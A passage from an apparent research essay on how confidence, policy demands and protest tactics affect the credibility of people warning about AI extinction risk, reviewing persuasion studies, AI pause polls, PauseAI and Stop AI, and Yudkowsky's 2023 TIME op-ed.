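Listeners punish misplaced confidence more harshly than a hesitant mistake. *Confidence as an expression of commitment* (Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, 2017) explains this by proposing that a confident speaker stakes her reputation on the claim. Listeners have a reason to accept it because her reputation will suffer if it proves unreliable. If speakers could be confidently wrong without consequence, sounding confident would soon mean nothing. It would follow that the penalty is heaviest when people believed her because she was so sure, and lighter when she gave them reasons they could weigh for themselves.

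### Unsure speakers and uncertain forecasts

"I'm not sure, but I think the Cubs will win" and "There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" both express doubt, but listeners react to them differently. The first is about the speaker's state of mind, while the second is about the game, and a speaker can say it with complete assurance.

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants forecast uncertain events, such as that day's sports results, after hearing from an adviser. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who expressed uncertainty about the outcome as a probability, a range of scores, or a statement that one team was "more likely" to win. The one exception, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020), was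 the word "probably", which people disliked hearing from an otherwise confident adviser. When choosing between two advisers, participants more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain.

The same pattern appears when people decide whether to act on advice. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) let participants choose between their own forecast and an adviser's. In all but one of the studies, participants were at least as likely to choose the adviser's forecast when it included a range as when it didn't, and often more likely.

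The students' preference for the extreme financial adviser may not contradict these results, because that adviser said 80% where the other said 65%, so both gave uncertain advice. The sports studies instead compared a 57% forecast with a flat statement that the team would win. People may prefer a more confident forecast but still distrust one that leaves no room for error. *Expert witness confidence and juror personality* (2009) fits this reading, since it found that expert witnesses with moderate confidence seemed the most credible.

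The effect of confidence also depends on the listener. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people inclined to reflect saw moderately confident forecasters as more expert than highly confident ones. This preference disappeared when there were signs that the outcome was nearly certain. Presumably these listeners consider how predictable the outcome is and think less of forecasters who seem unaware that it is hard to predict. Forecasters who made several predictions also seemed more expert if their confidence varied from one to the next. A researcher who is 95% sure of extinction but only 40% sure of when it will happen may therefore sound more expert than one who is 95% sure of both.

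In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) offer weaker evidence for the same preference. They wrote texts about artificial sweeteners that ranged from very hedged to absolutely certain, then had a language model rewrite each one a hundred times in succession, which moved them all towards moderate confidence. For the texts at both extremes, readers found the rewritten versions more credible than the originals and their level of confidence more appropriate. But the rewriting also changed much else, so readers may simply have preferred the model's prose.

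Small differences in wording can also matter. *“I am certain” is less credible than “It is certain”* (2024) reports the finding stated in its title. Saying “I am certain” may remind listeners that they are hearing one person's opinion.

Most of these findings suggest that a speaker who says firmly that the risk from AI is about 10% will be more believable than one who says "I'm not sure, but AI might kill us all", even though the second speaker claims less. The believability of "AI will kill everyone" is harder to predict, because it depends on whether the audience thinks anyone could know that.

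### How the same claim can count for or against a speaker

Listeners can hear the same claim of near-certainty and reasonably draw opposite conclusions about the speaker. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a speaker is a crank and a 90% chance that she is a sound expert. He also thinks that 50% of cranks would claim to be nearly certain of a coming catastrophe, but only 5% of sound experts would. If the speaker then says she is nearly certain, he should raise his estimate of the chance that she is a crank from 10% to about 53%.

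By Bayes' rule, the listener should multiply the odds of "crank" by the ratio of those two percentages:

(10 / 90) × (50 / 5) ≈ 1.11

Odds of 1.11 to 1 mean the speaker now has about a 53% probability of being a crank, up from less than half before that one sentence.

A second listener begins at the same 10% but assumes that people who really know a subject are usually sure about it. He thinks that 80% of sound experts would claim near-certainty, along with the same 50% of cranks. The ratio is now 50 / 80, and the probability that she is a crank falls to about 6%. This is the confidence heuristic written as arithmetic. The same assumptions also fix what each listener would have thought of a speaker who did not claim near-certainty:

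| Listener's assumption | Chance of "crank" after a claim of near-certainty | Chance of "crank" without one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of sound experts would claim it | 53% | 6% |
| 80% of sound experts would claim it | 6% | 22% |

If a speaker addressing both listeners claims near-certainty, the first will think she's a crank, but if she doesn't, the second will wonder whether she knows her subject.

The listener's starting estimate also matters, so an eminent scientist can sound certain with less damage to her credibility than an unknown one. If the first listener had begun at 1%, perhaps because the speaker had a famous scientific record, her claim would have raised the estimate only to about 9%.

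The 2023 survey of AI researchers gives some support to the first listener's assumption in the case of extinction from AI, since probably only one or two in a hundred put the risk above 90%. But near-certainty is rare among them because most don't accept the case for it. If that case is right, the researchers who have understood it best may be the ones who are nearly certain. So the listener can't choose the percentages without some view of the argument, which he was hoping to avoid judging.

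### Does overconfidence mark fringe views?

Some evidence supports the first listener's assumption that cranks are unusually sure of themselves. In *Knowledge Overconfidence is Associated with Anti-Consensus Views on Controversial Scientific Issues* (2022), Light, Fernbach and colleagues report five studies of issues on which scientists largely agree, such as vaccination and genetically modified food. They tested how much people knew about each issue and asked how much they thought they knew. The people most opposed to the consensus scored lowest on the tests but rated their own knowledge highest.

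Light says in Portland State University's *Overconfidence bolsters anti-scientific views, new PSU study finds* that this pattern did not appear for climate change, evolution or the big bang, possibly because views on some issues depend more on political or religious identity. *Due deference to denialism* argues more broadly that dissent from science is systematically related to political allegiance but not to knowledge. *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food* found that people who thought they knew more were more likely to agree with scientists about both genetically modified food and global warming, the reverse of Light's result.

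A British survey suggests how both results could be true. In *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues (2023) asked 2,051 adults whether claims for the benefits of genetics are exaggerated and whether the people in charge of it can be trusted. People with strong views either way were more confident than those in the middle that they understood the science, but only the strong supporters' confidence was justified by their scores on a test of twelve true-or-false questions. If self-rated knowledge is high at both ends, a study that compares opponents with people who merely don't object will find that opponents think they know more, while a study with many enthusiasts may find the opposite.

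Among the public, people who feel sure tend to hold strong views of any kind, and those who overestimate their knowledge tend to be more hostile to the science. But the gap between what people thought they knew and what they did know correlated only weakly with distrust of those in charge (0.10) and with the belief that the benefits are exaggerated (0.17).

Even a strong correlation among the public would be weak evidence about a specialist who warns of extinction. The opponents in these studies stood out for doing badly on tests of basic facts, and a researcher who has spent twenty years on AI would pass such a test. They also overestimated how much they knew, whereas "95%" is a forecast, and people can know a subject thoroughly and still forecast badly. Light and colleagues measured opposition to consensus on topics that had one, but AI researchers have no consensus on extinction, so a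 very high figure doesn't contradict any established result.

A better reason to discount a specialist's confidence is that specialists in general are overconfident. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* reports that experts' predictions are more accurate than novices' but also more precise, so both groups are often equally overconfident. Some kinds of experience raise confidence without raising accuracy. The same reason applies to sceptics. Yann LeCun's figure of less than 1% for the risk from AI expresses as much certainty as Roman Yampolskiy's 99%, though people are unlikely to consider LeCun a crank for it.

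### Forecasts that nobody can score in time

People usually become less overconfident by practicing with prompt, clear feedback, and listeners usually protect themselves from an overconfident adviser by checking whether the adviser's predictions come true. Neither works for a forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be left to check it. And if governments act on the warning and people survive, nobody can show that they would have died otherwise.

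Events can count against an extinction warning only if it has a date. Suppose that one forecaster puts the chance of extinction by 2035 at 95% and another puts it at 10%. If people are still alive in 2036, that outcome favors the second forecast by 18 to 1, because the second gave it a 90% chance and the first gave it 5%. The first forecaster can lose credibility if people survive but can't gain any if they don't, because extinction would leave no one to judge the forecast. The second forecaster looks better with each year that passes without extinction, even if the 10% was only a guess.

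Sah and colleagues make a similar point about political candidates and management consultants, whose predictions are often too vague, conditional or distant to check. They expect confidence to help such speakers, at least by increasing their influence over what people do. The study's participants who received no feedback most closely resemble members of the public learning about AI, and they largely followed confident advice. But they had one adviser and no other information, whereas people who read about AI risk can find an equally confident expert who disagrees.

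The commitment theory also applies poorly here. Confidence is informative only if speakers are penalized more for being confidently wrong than for being confidently right, and someone who forecasts extinction may never face that penalty. She may be ridiculed or lose standing among colleagues right away. Her willingness to accept this shows that she is sincere, but not that she is right, because the ridicule comes before anyone knows the answer and would come whether she was right or wrong.

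Listeners therefore fall back on earlier forecasts that can already be checked. In the car-accident study, an error about an unrelated detail was enough to reverse participants' opinion of the witnesses, which suggests that listeners will do this readily. A researcher who confidently predicted a particular AI capability by a particular year, and was wrong, can expect critics to bring it up when she warns about extinction. Critics have examined the past forecasts of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the TIME op-ed, in this way. Checking old forecasts is a fair test of whether a researcher tends to be overconfident. It is a poorer test of her argument about superintelligence, which could be sound even if she gets the dates wrong.

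A good record also makes a speaker more believable. In the weight-guessing experiment, people who paid for feedback rated their adviser's credibility at 3.96 if they learned that the adviser was accurate and 2.94 if they learned that the adviser was inaccurate. The worried forecasters in Epoch AI's study have a record of accuracy that they can show a sceptical audience.

The other fallback is to ask what the speaker's colleagues think, and people give this some weight, but not much. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, participants believed a scientist's claim 0.14 standard deviations less when the person disputing it had relevant expertise. Whether that person had a conflict of interest made no significant difference to belief. If the same is true of AI, an industry scientist who dismisses the danger may weaken a warning about as much as an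 independent scientist would.

How the colleagues phrase their opinions could matter more. Mislavsky (2019), in *Combining probability forecasts*, reports that people average numerical forecasts from several forecasters but treat verbal ones as reinforcing each other. After hearing several forecasts of "likely", they think an event is very likely, and verbal forecasts below 50% push them toward zero in the same way. A reader who hears five AI researchers each call extinction "unlikely" may therefore conclude that it is very unlikely. If each had said 10%, the reader would probably have settled on about 10%, which is much more alarming.

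Colleagues' opinions are as untested as the speaker's own, because none of the researchers in the AI surveys has had feedback on a forecast of human extinction. Averaging their answers reduces individual errors, but not errors that most of them share.

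## How drastic proposals change the standing of the speaker and of allies

Listeners who can't test a forecast of extinction can still judge the forecaster's proposed response. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would cost AI companies a great deal, would have to bind people who oppose it, and has few precedents. Listeners who dislike the proposal may trust the speaker less or decide that the danger can't be real. They may also change their view of other people who worry about AI, including those who propose much milder measures.

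### Disliking the remedy and doubting the problem

People sometimes doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the proposed remedy, a tendency called solution aversion. Campbell and Kay (2014) proposed in *Solution Aversion* that this partly explains why US Republicans are more sceptical of climate science than Democrats. On their account, many Republicans mainly object to government regulation, and they doubt global warming because regulation is the remedy they hear about most.

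In one experiment described in Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), participants read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, and then read about a policy response. Among Republicans, 22% said they believed temperatures would rise at least that much when the policy was a carbon tax or other regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market. Democrats gave the same answers either way.

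Liberals reacted similarly to a remedy that offended them. In an experiment on violent break-ins, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down the frequency of break-ins when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

The 33-point gap is startling and probably larger than the true gap. The experiments had 120 to 188 participants each, so only a few dozen Republicans can have read each version. With 30 in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 10 to 56 points.

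Campbell and Kay also worked on a much larger study, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of the messages shifted several attitudes, but only by 1 to 4 percentage points, with about the same effect on Democrats and Republicans. Solution aversion may still be real, but it would be surprising if changing the proposed remedy had eight times the effect of the best of those messages.

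If the effect carries over to AI, a call for a ban will make the danger seem least real to people who oppose regulation on principle or work in the industry. The same call could make extinction easier to believe in for people who already resent AI companies, because they would be glad to see the companies shut down.

When listeners have to take a speaker's word for a danger, they can reasonably ask whether she wanted the remedy before she found the problem. A lifelong critic of big technology companies who concludes that AI must be banned gives weaker evidence of danger than a researcher who reaches the same conclusion even though a ban would hurt her career. Solution aversion is the tendency to doubt a problem because one dislikes the proposed solution. Troy Campbell calls it illogical, since a solution has no bearing on whether the problem exists. That is true of facts such as the temperature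 in 2100, but a speaker's preferred solution can still affect how much weight her word deserves.

### Scientists who recommend a policy

Many scientists fear that they will lose credibility if they recommend any policy. In 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested whether this happens in an experiment with more than 1,200 American adults, and published the results in 2017. Participants read the biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and a Facebook post in which he promoted an interview he had given. The post had six versions, ranging from one that only reported recent evidence, such as the level of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, to one that called for a specific policy.

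One of Kotcher's co-authors wrote in The Conversation that Wilson was as credible when he called for action on climate change as when he described new evidence. He also kept his credibility when he argued for cutting emissions from coal-fired power plants. His credibility fell only when he recommended building more nuclear plants, and the Earth-science magazine Eos reported that the drop was slight. Kotcher's team took this to suggest that the particular policy matters more than advocacy itself.

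The experiment tested a mild form of advocacy. Participants never saw the interview, and they rated every version of the post as more scientific than political. Conservatives found Wilson less credible than other participants did, whether or not he recommended anything.

Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, varied the remedy more systematically. They asked 2,453 American adults to read an op-ed by another Dr. Wilson on flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. He only described the danger in one version, also called for a law to warn the public about it in a second, and also called for a law to regulate or mandate a solution in a third. Participants rated his credibility on an eight-point scale. The table shows how far each proposal raised or lowered his rating compared with the version without one.

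| Topic | How controversial the mandate seemed (1 to 5) | Credibility after proposing a mandate | Credibility after proposing a public warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 3.64 | −0.38 | +0.22 |
| Climate change | 3.51 | +0.01 | +0.29 |
| Marijuana | 3.25 | +0.17 | −0.05 |
| Severe weather | 3.20 | +0.26 | +0.28 |

Four of the changes were statistically significant: the loss from the flu mandate, the gain from the severe-weather mandate, and the gains from public warnings about severe weather and climate change. So a scientist who asks for something mild can seem more credible than one who asks for nothing.

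The more controversial participants found a mandate, the worse it was for Wilson. This could be luck, since four topics would fall in that order by chance one time in 24, but it fits what happened to the scientist who recommended nuclear power.

The flu mandate would have required all Americans to get a flu shot every year. Wilson called it "simple and inexpensive", the same words he used for hand-washing signs, so people were presumably objecting to the compulsion. Even so, his standing fell by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. Perceived motives explained part of the effect of his proposals, particularly whether participants thought he wanted to serve the public.

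A ban on superintelligence is at least as coercive as compulsory vaccination, but it would coerce different people. Every participant could imagine being forced to get vaccinated. Hardly anyone trains large AI models, so most people could support a ban without expecting to give up anything they now have, while an engineer at an AI company would expect to lose her work.

Merely telling people what to do does not seem to harm a speaker's credibility on average, even on a divisive subject. In *Using Normative Language When Describing Scientific Findings*, Agley, Xiao and colleagues (2023) showed 1,526 American adults a social media post about a study of face masks and COVID-19. Half of them saw a version that added the study's recommendation that everyone in the country start wearing masks immediately. The researchers expected the recommendation to reduce trust, but found no such effect. Participants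 rated the scientist's credibility at 4.96 out of seven with the recommendation and 4.87 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Trust in science in general was 3.72 out of five in both groups.

On one of the experiment's five measures, liberals trusted the post's author more when the post included the recommendation, and conservatives trusted the author more when it didn't. That result was borderline and may be a fluke. The experiment took place in September 2022, when Americans had been hearing advice to wear masks for more than two years. People might react worse to a demand they have never heard before.

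### Scientists who join protests

Going to a protest has worse consequences for a scientist than writing an op-ed, especially if the scientist is arrested. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which each participant read about two environmental scientists, only one of whom was an activist.

In the first experiment, with 491 Americans, the activist scientist attended rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other scientist gave interviews and wrote for the public. Participants rated the activist slightly less competent (5.44 versus 5.65 out of seven) and slightly more hypocritical. They rated both scientists equally moral and friendly, and agreed with them to about the same extent.

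The second experiment, with 636 participants, concerned civil disobedience. The activist scientist organised street protests and had recently been arrested while trying to block trains carrying plastic goods or methane gas to a port. The other scientist taught classes and organised a lecture series.

| What participants rated | Non-activist | Activist with an arrest | Difference in standard deviations |
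|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise (1 to 7) | 6.24 | 5.42 | 0.63 |
| Integrity (1 to 7) | 5.98 | 5.33 | 0.47 |
| Goodwill (1 to 7) | 6.07 | 5.07 | 0.67 |
| Credibility of the findings (0 to 10) | 8.15 | 6.71 | 0.54 |
| Own intention to act (0 to 10) | 6.99 | 6.31 | 0.23 |
| Trust in scientists in that field (1 to 7) | 5.52 | 5.13 | 0.25 |

This time participants also put less faith in the activist's findings and were less inclined to act on them, though they still rated the activist well above the middle of every scale. The lower ratings for expertise are odd, because an arrest is not evidence of how well someone understands greenhouse gases. People seem to form an overall impression of the scientist and then lower all their ratings to match.

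The design probably exaggerates the activist's loss of standing. Everyone saw the two scientists one after the other, which invites comparison, and the text about the non-activist praised her for answering questions openly and giving "evidence-based information". The activist was also "urging individuals to take drastic action", so the experiment changed her demand and her tactics together.

In an earlier experiment by Friedman with left-leaning college students, a scientist's arrest made readers worry more about climate change and did not hurt the scientist's credibility. Thürmer and colleagues point out that their participants rated the arrested scientist about as highly as Friedman's had. The two studies' results differed because Thürmer's participants rated the non-activist much higher than Friedman's did.

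The size of the penalty depended on the audience. The credibility of the findings fell from 8.88 to 8.10 among participants who described themselves as activists, and from 7.79 to 5.98 among everyone else. People on the left and people who trusted science also minded less. A scientist who protests will therefore hear milder reactions from friends who belong to these groups than from other people.

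### Extreme demands and extreme tactics

A demand can be more or less extreme than the tactics used to press it. Someone can ask for something extreme in an op-ed, whereas in 2021 the campaign group Insulate Britain blocked motorways to make an ordinary demand, that the government insulate people's homes.

The best evidence on tactics comes from *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020), which defines extreme protest as behaviour that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. In all six experiments, participants supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics, whether it was campaigning for animal rights, against Donald Trump or against abortion. In five of the six, they also supported the cause itself less.

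Feinberg and colleagues attribute the effect to how much observers identified with the protesters, or saw them as people like themselves. Observers thought the extreme actions were immoral, felt less connected to the people taking them, and so no longer wanted to be on their side. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the dilemma in the paper's title is that the protests most likely to get attention from people in power also reduce public support.

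These experiments show little about extreme demands because they varied how people protested. Comparing studies suggests that demands harm credibility less than protest methods do. The most controversial demand that Beall and colleagues tested lowered the scientist's credibility by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while civil disobedience lowered scientists' credibility by roughly half of one in the experiment by Thürmer and colleagues. The comparison is imprecise, since the designs differ and nobody in either study called for anything like a worldwide ban.

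None of these researchers asked whether the speaker seemed fringe, and a drastic demand may do more damage there than it does to trust.

### Drastic by whose standard?

The American public does not seem to find a pause in AI development drastic. In April 2023, shortly after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, the polling company YouGov found that between 58% and 61% of Americans supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, depending on the wording of the question. The same month, the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults about a pause on AI research, using more neutral wording. It found that 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed it.

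Polls about superintelligence have had similar results. In a January 2025 YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI, 60% of respondents in Britain favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025 and found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted fast development without regulation.

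Both sponsors of the superintelligence polls campaign for restrictions, and the polls' wording matters a great deal. "Not until it is proven safe" sounds like the rule for new medicines, but nobody knows how to prove that a superintelligent system is safe, so the condition could amount to an indefinite ban. A respondent who agrees with it might reject "shut it all down", though the two policies could have the same effect for many years.

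People also give up nothing by agreeing with a pollster. The pollsters didn't ask them to accept slower medical research, a smaller pension fund or a confrontation with China in return. In the study by Voelkel and colleagues, several messages changed what people said about the climate, but none made them donate more to environmental causes.

AI researchers are much less keen than the public on slowing down. In a 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Only 5% chose "much slower", the answer closest to a pause. A call for a ban therefore proposes something that most of the public accepts in polls but very few researchers wanted in 2023.

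Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher and entrepreneur, called the six-month moratorium proposed in the 2023 open letter "a terrible idea", and he and Yann LeCun held a public discussion to argue against it. No leading company paused. Someone who proposes a pause can thus seem reasonable to most voters and naive to most of her colleagues. A journalist who asks a few AI researchers for comment will hear mainly from the second group and may pass on their judgement to readers who would otherwise have supported a pause.

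### Bans in Congress and Parliament

By 2026 lawmakers had taken up the most drastic proposals. In September of that year, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the United States. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill reached the British Parliament the same year, but neither bill has become law.

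The libertarian magazine Reason attacked the American bill in November 2026, saying in a headline that it "Would Criminalize Today's AI". A critic can object to the bill's reach in this way without denying that superintelligence would be dangerous or calling the sponsors cranks. According to the same article, Casar had by then named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Sanders, by contrast, repeated his call for a pause and a ban in a Senate speech in early December.

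A bill backed by a well-known senator is harder to dismiss as the idea of a few eccentrics, whatever its chances of passing, but his backing also associates the proposal with a party. Sanders is one of the most left-wing members of the Senate. If solution aversion works as Campbell and Kay describe, some conservatives who were open to the warning will find the danger less believable now that they associate it with him and with a new federal department. The polls on pausing AI all predate the bill, so they can't show whether this has happened.

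### What radicals do for moderates

Campaigners sometimes argue that drastic proposals help moderate allies, because a group that asks for safety tests looks sensible next to one that demands a total ban. Others worry that the public will judge everyone in the movement by its most extreme members. Sociologists call either outcome a radical flank effect, meaning a rise or fall in support for moderates caused by more radical voices on the same side. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, note that a flank can be radical in its tactics, in its political demands, or in its beliefs, language and willingness to compromise.

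Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran the first experiments on how a radical group affects support for its moderate allies, and published them in 2022 as *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. In two experiments, one about animal rights and one about the climate, a total of 2,772 participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement. The description of the moderate group never changed. Participants supported it more when the second group was radical, because the moderates then seemed less radical and participants identified with them more.

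Simpson and colleagues also varied the radicals' tactics and agenda separately. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, produced the benefit to moderates, but a radical agenda alone did not.

This is a problem for the argument that extreme demands make moderate ones look reasonable. The 2023 TIME op-ed made an extreme demand, a shutdown, in a magazine, and these experiments give little reason to think that such a demand helps people who want licensing or safety tests. They don't rule it out, because a demand could still change what politicians are willing to discuss, which takes longer than an online experiment and involves different people.

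Willer and Feinberg also worked on the experiments in which extreme protest made movements less popular. The two sets of findings are compatible, because vandalism can lower support for the vandals while raising it for a more moderate group in the same movement. But in most of the earlier experiments, public support for the cause also fell, so a moderate organisation might gain supporters while fewer people want what it is asking for.

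Later experiments found this benefit in some cases but not others. Dasch and colleagues gave 485 people in the United Kingdom an invented news article about two groups protesting against a university's decision to cut back on environmentally friendly food. In the versions used to test support for the moderates, one group was always peaceful. The other was either peaceful too, or physically harassed people and injured a security guard. Violence by the second group raised support for the peaceful one from 3.36 to 4.12 on a seven-point scale, an increase of half a standard deviation.

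Dasch and colleagues repeated the test with 455 Americans, this time asking about an anti-fracking movement, and found no statistically significant gain for the peaceful group. Instead, people supported a violent group about half a standard deviation less when the other group was peaceful than when both were violent. Participants who cared about the environment reacted more strongly to the groups' tactics than those who didn't.

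In November 2022, members of Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted an end to new oil and gas projects, climbed the gantries over the M25 motorway around London and stopped traffic on several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protests for *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more conventional environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth.

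The rise is small, and the surveys had no comparison group of people who had missed the news. The annual United Nations climate summit was also meeting that week, which might have reminded people that they approve of environmental charities. Still, if disruption on one of Britain's busiest roads had badly harmed moderate groups, the surveys should have shown a fall in support.

### When contrast helps and association harms

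Dasch and colleagues, however, list several studies of real events in which radical action coincided with losses for the wider movement. Green parties won fewer votes in places close to environmental sabotage. An unexpected riot in Barcelona reduced support for an anti-austerity movement. Violent protest by black Americans pushed white voters towards the Republicans and moved public discussion from civil rights to social control. Other cases were more favourable. For example, conservatives who lived near a mixture of peaceful and violent Black Lives Matter protests in 2020 seem to have become more supportive of some of the protesters' policy goals.

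One likely reason for the disagreement is how easily people can tell the groups apart. In the experiments that found a benefit, participants read about two groups with different names and conduct, then rated each. A voter who hears about a riot on the evening news may know only that "the protesters" set fire to something. If she has never heard of the moderate group, she can't give it credit for staying peaceful.

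The kind of decision people are making also matters. Someone who has seen a violent group can show approval of the peaceful one by joining it or donating to it, which is what the experiments measured. People deciding whether to vote for a green party are judging the whole cause, so they can't easily reward the moderates and punish the radicals.

Scientists may be especially likely to be judged by each other's actions because people think of them as members of a profession. In the civil disobedience experiment, reading about one scientist's arrest lowered trust in other scientists working on the same subject by a quarter of a standard deviation. In Kotcher's experiment, a fictional scientist who recommended policies on Facebook did not lower trust in his colleagues. If AI is similar, a researcher who signs a letter demanding a ban mainly risks her own reputation, while one who chains herself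 to a data centre may make the public a little more suspicious of all AI safety researchers.

Moderates can try to increase the contrast between themselves and radicals by publicly rejecting them. This probably works better when they reject the radicals' tactics than when they reject their demands. A researcher can easily condemn violence and still insist that the danger is real, but if she calls a ban absurd, listeners may think she doesn't believe her own warning, especially if she has put the risk of extinction at 10%.

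### PauseAI and Stop AI

Two protest groups in the small movement against advanced AI differ in their demands and tactics. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international agreement to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems. It campaigns by lawful means such as demonstrations and letters to politicians. Stop AI, based in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban, and its members have been arrested for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

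Both groups ask for far more than any government has agreed to. Only Stop AI also uses radical tactics, and blocking a door is much milder than the riots and injuries in the experiments on violent flanks. The M25 protest, which was disruptive but peaceful, is probably the closest match in those studies.

In November 2025 OpenAI told staff to stay inside its San Francisco offices after what it believed was a threat of violence. WIRED reported that the suspected threat came from someone previously associated with Stop AI. The group said it was committed to nonviolence, had expelled the person and had warned the police. It would be wrong to treat the suspected threat as a tactic of Stop AI, let alone of people who warn about AI in general.

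The contrast effect may not work on the general public, because it requires people to know that PauseAI and Stop AI are different organisations, and their names mean nearly the same thing. Someone who saw a headline about the lockdown could easily attribute it to either group, or to "AI doomers". People who follow AI closely are better able to tell the groups apart, and some of them may think more highly of PauseAI as a result.

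No published experiment seems to have shown people a radical AI group beside a moderate one and measured how their view of the moderates changes. Predictions have to rely on studies of animal rights and climate activism, where most participants already had an opinion of the movement and could name at least one respectable organisation in it. PauseAI has nothing like the reputation that Friends of the Earth had built over half a century before climate protesters climbed gantries over the M25. The first thing many people hear about protest against AI may be that an office had to lock its doors.

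## The 2023 TIME op-ed and its reception

On March 29, 2023, TIME published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley who had been warning about AI for more than twenty years. It presented a mass audience with both a prediction of near-certain extinction and a drastic demand that included a willingness to use airstrikes. No version was published without the airstrikes, so the reaction can't show clearly whether people were responding to the prediction or the demand. It does show what happens to a heavily conditional argument when journalists report it.

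### What Yudkowsky wrote

Yudkowsky's central claim was that "the most likely result" of building an AI much smarter than people, "under anything remotely like the current circumstances", was the death of "literally everyone on Earth". He gave no numerical probability. "Most likely" leaves some room for doubt, but he removed most of it in the next sentence by calling this outcome "the obvious thing that would happen".

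Yudkowsky thought that people could in principle survive creating something smarter than themselves, but that they would need preparation, new scientific insights and probably a different kind of AI, because nobody understands how current systems work inside. He thought the safety problem could easily take thirty years to solve, and that nobody would survive a failed first attempt to try again. OpenAI planned to have a future AI do the work, and he wrote that DeepMind had no plan.

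Yudkowsky was much less sure about other things. He said that nobody could calculate in advance when AI would become dangerous, and that current AI systems were probably only imitating talk of self-awareness. If Palmeira and Heath are right that forecasters seem more expert when their confidence varies, this should have made him seem more expert to reflective readers, at least those who read the whole piece.

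Towards the end of the op-ed, Yudkowsky left out the hedge "most likely" when he wrote "If we actually do this, we are all going to die" and, a little later, "If we go ahead on this everyone will die". A journalist could therefore omit the hedge without misquoting him.

Yudkowsky's main demand was an indefinite, worldwide halt to the large training runs that produce the most powerful AI models, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the big clusters of GPUs (the chips used for training) and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power allowed for any one system and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient.

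The passage on enforcement became notorious. Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing "a full nuclear exchange", and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of such an exchange to make large training runs less likely.

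He also explained why he put it so starkly. He argued that a demand this large can succeed only if policymakers realise that business as usual will kill their own children. Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard about the risk, they often said that maybe nobody should build such AI. He thought those people deserved to know how bad the situation was and what it would take to fix it.

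The reasoning is sound but incomplete. No government would accept a ban on this scale to avert a modest danger, but people may believe in the danger and still not support the ban. Solution aversion could also lead others to doubt the danger because they dislike the ban.

### The milder letter of the same week

Yudkowsky was responding to *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. He respected those who had signed and thought the proposed six-month pause was better than nothing, but he did not sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and the pause was not enough.

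The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to agree on safety rules. The letter doesn't mention extinction. It comes closest in a series of questions, such as "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?", and it ends by looking forward to a "long AI summer" in which people enjoy the benefits of existing systems. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that the pause would affect very few companies and would not stop AI research in general.

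Despite this restraint, critics called the letter a "hot mess" of "AI hype", according to an AFP report in The Star, *Elon Musk's AI letter is a 'hot mess' of hype, say critics* (2023). Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that four experts whose work the letter cited had expressed concern about it. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that signatories were backing away and that prominent names had turned out to be fake. The institute said pranksters had added names after the letter leaked before its planned release.

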